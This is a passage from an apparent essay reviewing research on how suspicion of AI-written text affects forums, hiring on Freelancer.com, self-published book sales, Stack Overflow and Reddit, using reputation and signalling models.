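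The meaning of the "bot" accusation changed too. In the early years, people used "bot" alongside words such as "software" and "script", often about accounts that posted the same thing repeatedly. Later, they used it alongside "troll", "idiot" and "moron". Of the twenty largest groups of similar tweets that drew accusations in 2021, thirteen were about politics. In a sample of American users, accuser and accused were mostly on opposite political sides, and the accusers were more often on the left.

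Assenmacher and colleagues also checked accounts that at least two people had directly accused, using Botometer, a program that estimates how bot-like an account is. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have slightly higher scores, with a correlation of 0.23. Afterwards, the number of accusers was almost unrelated to the score, with a correlation of 0.08. Botometer makes mistakes, and the researchers could not score accounts that no longer existed, which may have included many bots. Still, the changes in wording and topic are consistent with the scores.

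In *Disagree?* (2021), 151 people judged whether 24 Twitter accounts belonged to humans or bots. Only those more familiar with the subject were more likely to call an account a bot when they disagreed with its opinions. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), participants who could use bot-detecting software mostly used it to confirm what they already thought. An AI detector might likewise do little to settle a quarrel on a forum if members run it only on their opponents' posts.

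A similar bias appears when people judge videos. Poliscidata summarises a study in which partisanship strongly predicted how accurately people judged real political videos, but not how accurately they judged deepfakes. If this holds more widely, political loyalty matters most when people judge genuine evidence, and the liar's dividend does its harm when they reject such evidence.

A biased accusation can be sincere. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who weren't told who wrote a set of poems preferred the ones they thought were by humans to the ones they thought were by AI, although on average they preferred the poems that AI had actually written. If people judge arguments the same way, a reader may sincerely conclude that a post they dislike came from a chatbot. Disagreement can also be a fair reason for suspicion if one side is known to have faked messages before.

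More recent accusations of AI writing rest on both evidence and impressions. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists reasons people gave for identifying real-world writing as AI-generated. Some were substantial, such as an admission of AI use or a marked change in a writer's style. Others were circular, such as "AI slop" and "obvious", and some people cited only "vibes". The list also includes harassment and disruptive editing, which are valid objections to a writer's conduct but poor evidence that a chatbot wrote the text.

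Biased accusations could leave a town unable to agree on what its residents want. Suppose the council receives 300 sincere objections to a proposal and 200 sincere messages of support, and each camp dismisses 40% of the other's messages as AI-written. Supporters then count 200 to 180 in their favour, while objectors count 300 to 120 in theirs. Both camps think they are the majority, so whichever loses the vote will think the council ignored the public.

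Such accusations are much easier to make than to answer. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) considers this problem at the International Criminal Court, where proving that a video is authentic can require original files, devices and expert testimony. Dashti proposes that the party presenting a recording first give basic evidence of where it came from. Anyone who wants a closer examination would then have to give a specific reason to doubt that recording, but would not have to prove it fake, which people without experts or access to the original files could rarely do.

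A forum could ask the same of its members. The resident would say which mornings she counted the vans, and a neighbour who remembered that roadworks had closed the street on one of those mornings would have good reason to question her. Saying "This sounds like ChatGPT" would not be enough. Someone careful could still invent a count without being caught, but a neighbour who disliked the resident's conclusion would have to find something wrong with what she said.

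## Do honest writers withdraw or change their style?

A resident who fears that neighbours will mistake her long posts for a chatbot's work can wait to be accused and then defend herself, but it is easier to write in a way that nobody would suspect, or not to post at all. If her long posts were worth reading, her caution hurts the forum even if nobody accuses her. Economists have studied how such caution among honest people can destroy a trade, and their best-known example is a car mechanic.

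### An honest mechanic with no customers

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a mechanic whose wish to look honest leaves him and his customers with nothing. The lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) give a version of the argument in which each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A dishonest mechanic replaces every engine. An honest one wants each car to get the right repair, but also cares about future business. Customers know which repairs the mechanic did before, but not what those cars needed.

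Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the customer and an honest mechanic, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. Half of the cars need a new engine, and a dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine, so he is worth −0.5 to a customer on average, while an honest mechanic who repairs every car correctly is worth 1. Customers therefore stay away once the odds that a mechanic is dishonest exceed two to one. Each engine he replaces in a row doubles those odds, because an honest mechanic replaces the engine only half of the time. If 1% of mechanics are dishonest, the odds start at 1 to 99. They reach 128 to 99 after seven engines in a row and 256 to 99 after eight, so the eighth would drive customers away.

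Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 and never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves that he is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does tune-ups. The tune-up leaves him 3 worse off today, but each later customer is worth 1 to him, so he prefers the tune-up if he expects more than three later customers.

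The eighth customer can predict this. She would get a tune-up whatever her car needed, which is worth −0.5 to her on average, so she doesn't hire him. Seven engine replacements in a row are therefore enough to end his business. After six, he has the same temptation to do a tune-up regardless of what the car needs, so the seventh customer doesn't hire him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, including the first, who also doesn't hire him.

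Making dishonest mechanics rarer would hardly help. If they made up 0.1% of the trade instead of 1%, customers would tolerate ten engine replacements in a row instead of seven, and the same reasoning would rule out all ten. The argument assumes that customers always hire a mechanic once they know he is honest. Without that assumption, an honest mechanic may sometimes find work, but Wolitzky explains that his average payoff still approaches zero as he gives more weight to the future.

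### From repairs to posts

In the forum version of this example, a regular writer takes the mechanic's place. Some questions need eight careful paragraphs and others need two lines, but a few members answer everything with long, polished text from a chatbot. Readers remember that a member's earlier posts were long and polished, but can't tell whether the questions required it. After several long posts, the resident who counted the vans answers the next hard question in two chatty lines to show that she isn't using a chatbot. Readers who expect this have no reason to open her posts, since they would find a thin answer to a hard question. Unlike the writer in the commitment game, who was tempted to use AI, she never wants to use it, but her attempt to prove this keeps her neighbours from learning what she knows.

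Applying the model to the forum requires several assumptions. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) identifies two that matter in general. Customers must be able to stay away, and anything that attracts them must carry some risk of looking like a dishonest person's work. Forum readers can stay away, but the second condition is doubtful. In one variation of the model, the mechanic can give away money in front of everyone, which a dishonest one would never do. An honest mechanic can do this once and keep his customers from then on. The resident could similarly invite her neighbours to count vans with her one morning.

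For honest writers to have a reason to shorten their posts, a short post must also be good evidence that its writer is not bluffing. Wolitzky notes that the result still holds if a dishonest mechanic can choose his repairs, as long as he gains only from replacing engines. But a chatbot can write two casual lines as easily as eight paragraphs. If bluffers were equally happy with either, a short post would not be evidence of honesty, and the resident would have no reason to shorten hers.

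Readers' knowledge and motives matter too. The mechanic's customers never find out what earlier cars needed, but a neighbour who knows the street can see that a question about deliveries called for figures and say so in a reply. Each customer also cares only about her own car. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the loss if they all have long-run aims. For example, a neighbour who wants the resident to keep counting vans may encourage her by opening a post he has doubts about. A forum of regulars is therefore safer than one where strangers pass through.

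A forum with a short memory also avoids this problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that the mechanic keeps his customers if they remember only a few recent repairs, but they then learn too little from his record to use it.

Finally, some people write as the subject demands, regardless of what others think of them. Ely and colleagues add mechanics like this to their model, who always do the right repair. In the example above, customers would keep coming if more than a third of mechanics were of this kind. If these mechanics and dishonest ones are both rare, the first group must vastly outnumber the second to keep customers coming.

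The premise that bluffers are few has some support. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, conservatively estimates that AI text was marginal there and often came from a small share of users, although it reached 9% in some communities in some months. But AI text got about as much engagement as human text. Readers apparently were not avoiding posts that sounded like a chatbot, so honest writers on Reddit would have gained little by changing their style to sound less like AI.

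A complete collapse requires so many conditions that it is unlikely on most forums. An honest writer may still change what she writes if just some readers hold a certain style against her.

### Penalties for sounding like AI

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models how writers respond to a penalty for seeming to use AI. A detector flags any text that has too much of some feature, such as stock phrases. The detector may be a program, or it may be readers who judge by style, in which case the penalty is a loss of reputation. Writers choose how much of the work to give to AI and how much to edit the result to avoid being flagged.

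A detector can lead some writers to use AI more. The table is a simplified example with illustrative numbers. The writer posts either her own text or AI text, and the penalty for being flagged is too large to risk. Stock phrases make both texts worse, and the AI text contains more of them.

| | Her own text | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her without stock phrases | 10 | 7 |
| Effort of producing it | 5 | 0.5 |
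| Value lost through stock phrases | 1 | 3 |
| **Payoff without a detector** | **4** | **3.5** |
| Effort of removing stock phrases | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **Payoff with a detector** | **2.5** | **3** |

Without a detector, the writer posts her own text. With one, she has to remove the stock phrases from whatever she posts, including the ones she thought of herself. Editing makes her own text worth 1.5 less to her but the AI text only 0.5 less, because it also removes the AI text's main fault, so she switches to AI. A harsher penalty would not stop her, because she avoids it by editing.

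She switches only because the detector would flag her own text too. If it flagged only AI text, she would post her own unedited and keep her 4. Detectors and readers do mistake human writing for AI writing, so too much suspicion on a forum could push some members into using the tool it is meant to keep out. Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that detection cannot increase anyone's AI use if editing cannot hide the feature, or if the feature makes a text better, as polish does.

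Penalising polish also rewards writers for making their texts worse. Quality can fall even when the detector flags only faults, such as stock phrases. Suppose a writer would have used AI because its arguments were better than hers. If she gives it up to avoid the penalty, her readers get fewer stock phrases but weaker arguments, and may be worse off overall.

A writer who refuses to use AI has no such choice. In the example, her payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 because she spends time editing her own words. Her readers benefit slightly because she cuts stock phrases, but they would have been worse off if they had been suspicious of thoroughness instead.

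Much depends on what readers treat as a sign of AI. Dibia suggests that book reviewers are starting to use "AI-generated" as shorthand for formulaic writing, and few people would miss that kind of writing if honest writers avoided it. The signs collected in *Contextuality and Contradictions* include promotional tone and "a lot of words about not much", but also hedging, overly complex sentences and writing that is "suspiciously sophisticated". If the resident is unsure of her figures for Friday because she had to leave early, but hides this because hedging sounds like a chatbot, her neighbours will trust the figures too much.

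In the model, writers know exactly what gets a text flagged. Forum members have to guess what their neighbours find suspicious, so a cautious writer may remove more than she needs to.

### Whom do readers suspect?

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* reports three experiments, with 940 Americans in total, on which writers are suspected of using AI. Each participant read press releases by four fictional freelancers, whose names and photographs suggested their gender, race or nationality. The researchers based all the press releases on human-written ones, but gave half of them wordier sentences and rarer words to make them sound like AI. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Participants said whether they thought the text was AI-generated, rated its quality, and said how likely they were to hire the freelancer on a scale from 0 to 100.

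| Comparison | Suspected more often | Suspected less often |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men, 42% | Women, 35% |
| Race | White men, 40% | Black men, 37% |
| Nationality | East Asian names, 42% | White American names, 35% |

The racial difference could easily be due to chance. The gender difference appeared only when the text sounded like AI, and the difference by nationality was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for writing style. The researchers suggest that participants saw men and East Asians as keener on technology, or assumed that people with East Asian names needed help with their English.

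The more strongly participants suspected AI, the lower they rated the writing. The likelihood of hiring fell from around 75 at the lowest level of suspicion to about 40 at the highest, and it fell by a similar amount for every group. Groups that attract more suspicion therefore lose more on average, but the difference is small. If suspicion caused the whole 35-point fall, a group that an extra 7% of readers suspected would lose about 2.5 points more on average, far less than the 35 points an individual could lose when strongly suspected.

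However, as in the second Airbnb experiment, some participants may have suspected AI because they disliked the writing. "Encounter affable villagers" would be a worse sentence than the original even if a person had written it. The researchers also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, and the hiring was hypothetical. The penalty for similar prose on a forum is probably smaller, because a resident's neighbours mainly want to know about the deliveries, whereas clients hire a copywriter for her prose.

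Participants often gave the same feature of a text as a reason for opposite conclusions about whether AI had written it, which makes it hard to write in a way that nobody suspects. Some took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, while others took them as a sign of a human writer. A writer who leaves in mistakes to seem human could convince some readers but make others suspicious.

### Have writers changed their style?

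Some writers say they have changed their style. Pal (2026) reports in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that AI detectors are leading people to rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. In an account published by McGill University, a writer describes realising in 2022 that ChatGPT used long sentences and frequent dashes, as they did. This seemed like a compliment at first, but when teachers and reviewers began using detectors, the writer gave up dashes, semicolons and runs of long sentences. *The Hyphen Is Not a Crime*, an opinion piece about universities, says that students feel compelled to "sanitize" their writing.

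These accounts show that some writers do change how they write, but not how common this is. Most of the changes they describe are to punctuation and phrasing, and a discussion loses little from them. The resident can replace her semicolons with full stops without making the forum worse off, though leaving out her paragraph about the bakery would.

Other people may be moving toward AI's style instead. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, says even people who don't use AI are starting to write more like it, because they now see its style as powerful and influential. By contrast, Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, investigates language change in which people avoid words they associate with AI. Both changes could happen at once among different writers. If Dehghani is right, more people's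 own prose will sound like a chatbot's, so readers could wrongly suspect more honest writers of using AI.

Word counts in published texts provide evidence of what writers did that doesn't depend on their own accounts. Jagadeesan and colleagues sampled 3,000 abstracts of computer science papers per month from 2013 to 2025 and identified the 100 words whose frequency changed most in each of nine three-year periods. Between October 2022 and September 2025, far more style words rose and then fell in frequency than in any earlier period, while words describing a paper's topic showed much less change. Writers may have started to remove words that readers had learned to suspect. But newer chatbots may also use those words less, and Jagadeesan and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Even if writers did remove the words, many may have been editing AI text rather than changing their own style.

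The long dash, which many readers associate with chatbots, has become more common. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) finds that its use rose in press releases from the US Congress between 2021 and 2025, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) finds an increase in medical papers posted before peer review. If some people have given up the dash out of caution, increased use by others has outweighed that decline.

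Writers who did give up the dash may be avoiding an outdated sign. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. The model's other habits differ from those of its rivals, such as Google's Gemini, which uses intensifiers 13 times as often as human writers. A writer who wanted to avoid sounding like any chatbot would have to track the habits of several models and change her style with each new version.

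An experiment can separate the effect of suspicion from such trends. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detector would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

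The warning had no measurable effect on vocabulary, sentence structure or the use of pronouns. Most people in both groups copied the chatbot's text almost word for word. The judges may have noticed a difference that these measures don't capture. But they made their 1,999 comparisons among only 41 texts, so a few unusually natural writers in the warned group could have produced the result. Writers also faced no consequences for being flagged, and because everyone had a chatbot, the experiment cannot show how a warning affects people who write unaided. Researchers could study that by having residents write at the library without internet access, especially if they counted the relevant facts and reasons that wary writers left out.

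### Who stays away from AI-run deliberation?

Withdrawal is harder to observe than a change of style, because someone who decides not to post leaves no text behind. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports an experiment on people's willingness to take part in organised deliberation, such as citizens' assemblies and online consultations, when the organisers openly use AI to run the discussion. The experiment did not test how people react when they suspect that other participants' contributions are AI-written.

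In February 2025, 1,850 people chosen to resemble Germany's adult population took part. Each read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion, drawn at random from twelve, including recruiting participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, participants rated their interest in joining such a discussion and answered questions about its quality, such as whether it would be fair.

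Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (the average answer was 3.95), a small difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. Quality ratings were 0.29 points lower, or about 0.22 standard deviations. People were especially reluctant to let AI summarise and organise arguments, which is where many researchers expect it to help most. They were about as happy with AI fact-checkers as with human ones.

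The penalty depended on what people thought of AI in general. Interest fell by about 0.47 points for someone whose concern about AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, but by only 0.13 for someone equally far below. The penalty was also larger among people who saw few benefits in AI, had little experience with it, or did not think of it as potentially humanlike. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation that does not follow the familiar lines of education or social background.

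These answers are about hypothetical discussions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that in earlier research, people who had experienced AI facilitation were more satisfied with it than with human facilitation. They argue that their participants were in a more realistic position, since most people invited to a deliberation have not tried AI facilitation either.

Suspected AI authorship might put off the same people, or it could affect them differently. People who distrust an AI moderator may worry that it will misrepresent them, while those who suspect AI posts may feel they are wasting their time on a machine. If the same people did leave a forum, they would tend to have little experience of AI and would probably be among the least likely to post AI text. Suppose that 5 of a forum's 100 writers use AI and a fifth of the other 95 leave. The forum loses 19 people who write for themselves,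 but the share of its writers who use AI rises only from 5% to 6%.

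## What has happened in hiring, publishing and online forums?

For four years, employers, book buyers and forum members have been deciding how much attention to give writing that might come from a chatbot, and websites have recorded many of their choices. These records cover millions of texts and decisions involving real money, which experiments rarely do. But human writing can get less attention because readers distrust it, because more texts compete with it, or because readers turn to AI instead, and records of clicks and sales seldom show which of these caused the decline.

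### What a tailored application was worth

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers worldwide apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications.

Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade proposals on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five of the questions were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the job details and understood what made the job difficult. The other four, about skills, experience, English and tone, counted half as much. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. The final scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small sample, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers'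 grades differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring highly. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring, or about three points, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $25.67 less. Good English and the other general qualities made no detectable difference.

Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a proposal. But the same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when spending longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even this small amount of effort was apparently enough to make tailoring a credible signal that a worker would do the job well.

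| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are for jobs posted from late March 2024. Scores were also more spread out by then, so the value of one extra point fell further, by almost two thirds. Employers had good reason to care less about scores, because a high score no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

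Galdin and Silbert estimated from clicks and rankings that employers considered five more applications per job than before, but a smaller share of the total. In the terms of the bluffing game, employers read more proposals but gave less weight to tailoring.

The timing hints at an availability effect. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised a considered applicant's chance of getting the job by 30–40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but average scores did not jump until April 2023, when the platform introduced its own AI tool. After April, the advantage fell to about 10%. Some employers may therefore have discounted tailoring before most of the AI text arrived. But each estimate covers two months, so the dates are imprecise. Galdin and Silbert also could not see who used ChatGPT outside the platform, so employers may instead have noticed the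 first AI proposals.

### A market without proposals

Other things besides the value of a proposal changed after 2022. For example, AI made programmers faster and perhaps changed which jobs employers needed to post. To isolate the effect of losing tailoring as a signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if writing took no effort. Anyone could then send a perfectly tailored proposal, so employers would learn nothing from proposals. Workers in the simulation therefore compete only on price and on visible characteristics such as their reputation on the platform.

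The table shows how much a worker's chance of getting a job changes. A worker's cost is the lowest payment that would make the job worthwhile.

| | All workers | Fifth with the lowest costs | Fifth with the highest costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +14% | +39% |

Able workers lose partly because employers can't recognise them, and partly because they tend to have higher costs and so find it harder to compete on price. Their reputations don't help much, since visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. The average winning price falls by 5%, employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs, and workers as a group are 4% worse off. Employers are very slightly better off, because lower prices more than make up for hiring less able workers.

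In the bluffing game, the informed writers also bore the whole loss, and readers were no worse off. But a town that chooses its street plan on poorer advice gets no lower price to make up for it.

The simulated market has no written proposals, by AI or by people. It shows what happens if employers can learn nothing from written applications, whether because AI text floods the market or because employers distrust all text. It indicates how large the harm could be, but does not show that the availability of AI would be enough to cause it. The estimated size also depends on the model, because Galdin and Silbert did not test workers' ability but inferred it from the prices workers asked and the time they spent on proposals.

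### Did employers discount letters written without the tool?

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the introduction of the same platform's AI tool on 19 April 2023. The tool let workers on certain paid plans generate a cover letter for the job they were applying for with one click. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and include every use of the tool. Employers could not see who had access to the tool or who had used it.

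The researchers measured tailoring by how many of a job post's distinctive words appeared in the letter. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been the least tailored benefited most from access to it, which reduced the differences that employers had relied on. Workers sent more than three quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the button.

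Before the tool was introduced, a well-tailored letter made an employer more likely to contact the applicant for a private conversation. This link had weakened within a month, and over the whole period it was 52% weaker.

| | Fall in the link between tailoring and being contacted |
|---|---|
| Letters written with the tool | 70% |
| Letters written without it | 36% |
| Employers who had hired on the platform in the previous three months | 51% |
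| Other employers | 29% |

Of the findings in these records, the 36% fall comes closest to showing harm to people who write for themselves. A worker who spent several minutes on a letter without the tool got about a third less benefit from tailoring it. But some of these workers may have used ChatGPT, which had been much improved a month earlier. Employers were also reacting to real AI text, since workers wrote about 17% of all letters with the platform's tool. Because *u*, as defined earlier, was well above zero, the study shows how readers react when many writers use AI, but not whether availability alone does harm.

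The share of AI text among the best-tailored letters may have been even higher than 17%. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. AI text therefore made up a larger share of the careful-looking proposals than of all proposals. The same could happen on a forum where few people use AI. Suppose AI wrote 5 of 100 posts, all of them long and orderly. If only 5 of the 95 human posts are long and orderly, AI wrote half of the posts that look careful. Readers would then have good reason to be wary of careful posts. This would be contamination, even though AI wrote only 5% of all posts.

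As tailoring lost value, employers relied more on workers' reputations. The link between a worker's reputation score and being contacted became 22% stronger, which favours established workers over newcomers. The share of jobs that led to interviews, hires and finished work did not change noticeably, and neither did pay. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost information, but Galdin and Silbert found that reputation is a weak guide to ability, which makes this doubtful. Employers could fill as many jobs as before and still choose less able people, and Cui and colleagues did not directly measure the ability of the workers chosen.

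### Can readers still recognise expertise?

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested how well readers judge writers whose work experience is known to the researchers. In 2023, they asked 343 people to write pitches for a job or a new business. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, each judged eight pitches and estimated the probability that the writer had worked in the field.

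Readers rated the pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher, but were no more likely to think that their writers were experts. Their average estimate was 45% with or without ChatGPT, when the correct figure was about 50%. However, they found it harder to tell which writers were experts when the pitches were written with ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in errors at 4–9%, based on measures of proportional change. But the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance.

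In the model that accompanies the experiment, AI's effect on readers' judgments depends on whether it helps experts or non-experts more. Suppose an expert's pitch is worth 4 points and a non-expert's is worth 2. If AI adds 0.5 points to the expert's pitch and 1.5 to the non-expert's, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, and readers make more mistakes. If it adds 1.5 to the expert's pitch and 0.5 to the non-expert's, the gap grows to 3, and readers make fewer mistakes. In the experiment, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more overall. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, it helped experts more, perhaps because they knew enough of the field's vocabulary to guide it. Readers then judged these writers more accurately on one of two measures.

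This supports the condition in the bluffing game that AI must help bluffers more than sincere writers. It also suggests that AI might help readers recognise that a resident who struggles with English knows the street well.

Readers in this experiment knew which pitches had been written with ChatGPT's help, so they did not wrongly suspect anyone of using it. The increase in errors reflects how AI changed the texts and how readers responded when told about it, not the effect of AI merely being available. Readers said they would pay an average of $39.37 for additional evidence about the writers of AI-assisted pitches, such as a background check or market research, and $37.27 for the other pitches, but they did not have to pay.

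### Why do human-written books earn less?

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched them to daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. The sales figures show that human authors earn less. This would happen if readers had stopped trusting books by people they don't know, even if AI books sold badly.

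| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 73% |
| Up to a quarter of the book | 17% | 16% |
| More than a quarter | 20% | 11% |

To compare new books fairly, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book was lower in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. Average revenue rose in 2024 before falling. Poor sales of books with detected AI text cannot explain the fall, because these figures exclude them.

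A more likely explanation is that more books were competing for readers. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only ninefold. These figures exaggerate the change because the sample begins with books published in January 2023, so all the books were new at first and many were past their best-selling weeks by 2026. Still, AI seems to have increased the supply. Of 385 authors who published at least one more book with substantial AI text after their first, 287 released books faster than before.

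Several details favour crowding over distrust as the explanation. Buyers kept buying AI books, which rose from almost none of sales to about 20%. Revenue per human book rose in only one genre group, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror. It rose by 35% there, and AI books had arrived latest and were least common in that group. A general distrust of unfamiliar authors would probably have affected those readers too, though distrust could also have grown genre by genre as readers met bad AI books.

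Readers who subscribe to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited don't pay separately for each book, so a bad choice wastes their time but no extra money. If distrust were the main problem, human books should be harmed less in genres where more titles are available through the service. But in those genres, their lead in share of sales over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. The comparison was not an experiment, and those genres may differ in other ways.

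Part of the evidence also simply reflects the number of AI books. Human books held about 88% of the places among the 25 bestselling titles in the sample in the genres and months with the least AI text, and about 63% in those with the most. AI books would take some of those places even if every reader chose at random.

Books published before ChatGPT's release could provide a better test. Readers can tell from the publication date that a chatbot did not write them, so distrust of AI should not hurt their sales, but they would still compete with all the new titles. If their sales held up while those of similar new books by human authors fell, distrust would be a plausible cause. Older books usually sell less, so researchers would have to compare their sales with those of books of the same age in earlier years.

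### Which questions left Stack Overflow?

Participation on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's launch, and a change in the kinds of questions people asked suggests that they were taking easier ones to chatbots. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from popular topics, on which chatbots had more text to learn from, to rare ones.

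This is what we would expect if people were using chatbots instead of the site. A beginner learning to write a loop can get a good answer from a chatbot in seconds. If people had left because they suspected that AI was writing the answers, hard questions should have declined at least as quickly, since wrong answers to those are harder to spot. The site also banned AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT's release, though it enforced the ban imperfectly.

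The evidence has two weaknesses. First, it measures shares of questions, and the share of advanced questions can rise while their number falls. If the site went from 100 questions a day to 25, the number of advanced ones would fall from 15 to about 13, even though their share more than tripled. Second, the study concludes that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in popular topics, but it estimated nearly the same decline in rare ones. The decline in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points a week under popular tags and by 0.11 under rare tags. Only the result for popular tags was statistically significant, but rare tags appear on so few questions that their trend is hard to measure.

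A question-and-answer site can lose answerers as well as questions. *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) models both losses and proposes a way to tell them apart. In a simplified example, 100 people ask one question each and 80 others can answer one each, so 80% of questions get an answer. If chatbots take away 40 of the questions, all of the remaining 60 can get an answer. If 50 of the 80 answerers also leave, only half of the 60 can. So if a site that is short of answerers loses questions and answers a smaller share of the rest, answerers must be leaving too.

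In Sun's model, the most able of the remaining answerers leave first because their own work is worth most to them and AI makes it more productive, not because they are offended or ignored. But wary readers could also drive them away by making answering less rewarding, so a falling answer rate alone would not show an availability effect. Researchers would also need to know whether good answers were getting fewer readers or less thanks before their authors left.

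The right remedy depends on the cause. Sun finds that encouraging people to publish solutions they found with AI would replace some of the lost questions and answers but not bring back contributors who had left. If the problem were distrust, publishing AI-assisted solutions might make it worse.

### Why did Google's AI summaries increase discussion on Reddit?

Chatbots usually keep people away from forums, but search engines can send people to them. Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written answers above the search results, with links to their sources. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, measured their effect on Reddit using one of Google's rules. The summaries may draw on ordinary Reddit communities but not on sexually explicit ones, although both appear in the normal search results.

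The researchers followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared ordinary communities with explicit ones before and after August 2024, when Google extended the summaries to six more countries. Daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to explicit ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest percentage gains. The summaries had no clear effect on the number of new posts, so they seem mainly to have brought people into existing discussions.

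Zhang and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A summary can replace a visit when someone wants a fact, such as the capital of France. When someone wants to know what it is like to live in Paris, a summary may lead them to a discussion they would not have found and make them want to read the rest. Consistent with this, the effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and experiences as in those built around facts. By contrast, another study they cite found that the summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia by about 15%.

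The gain depended on the summaries' limited abilities. Google later added AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. Communities about opinions and experiences then lost their advantage over factual ones in comments, and most of their advantage in the number of commenters.

Substitution and referrals can therefore explain much of what happened on both sites, even if no one became more suspicious of human writing. People stopped bringing basic questions to Stack Overflow because they could get answers elsewhere, and they came to Reddit because Google pointed them to discussions it could not fully replace.

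But the Reddit study, like the one on LinkedIn posts, could not have detected a general rise in suspicion, because that would have reduced comments in both kinds of community. The 12% increase measures the effect of the summaries and doesn't show whether members trust each other as much as they did in 2022. The comment count also includes any that AI wrote.

### Writers who want to influence a decision

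An employer reads a cover letter only to judge the applicant, whereas neighbours read a resident's post about delivery vans for the information in it. The hiring studies therefore apply best where a group has to judge a stranger's knowledge or sincerity, for example when neighbours decide whether to believe the resident's count of the vans. They are less relevant to arguments that readers can assess for themselves.

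Applicants also compete for a single job, so each has a reason to look better than the rest. Galdin and Silbert argue that AI weakens a signal when people write to persuade, but can improve communication when they write to inform, because it makes good information easier to produce. Deliberation involves both kinds of writing. Parents planning a safe route to school mostly want the same thing and have little reason to bluff, while shopkeepers and cyclists arguing over the same parking spaces are more like rival applicants.

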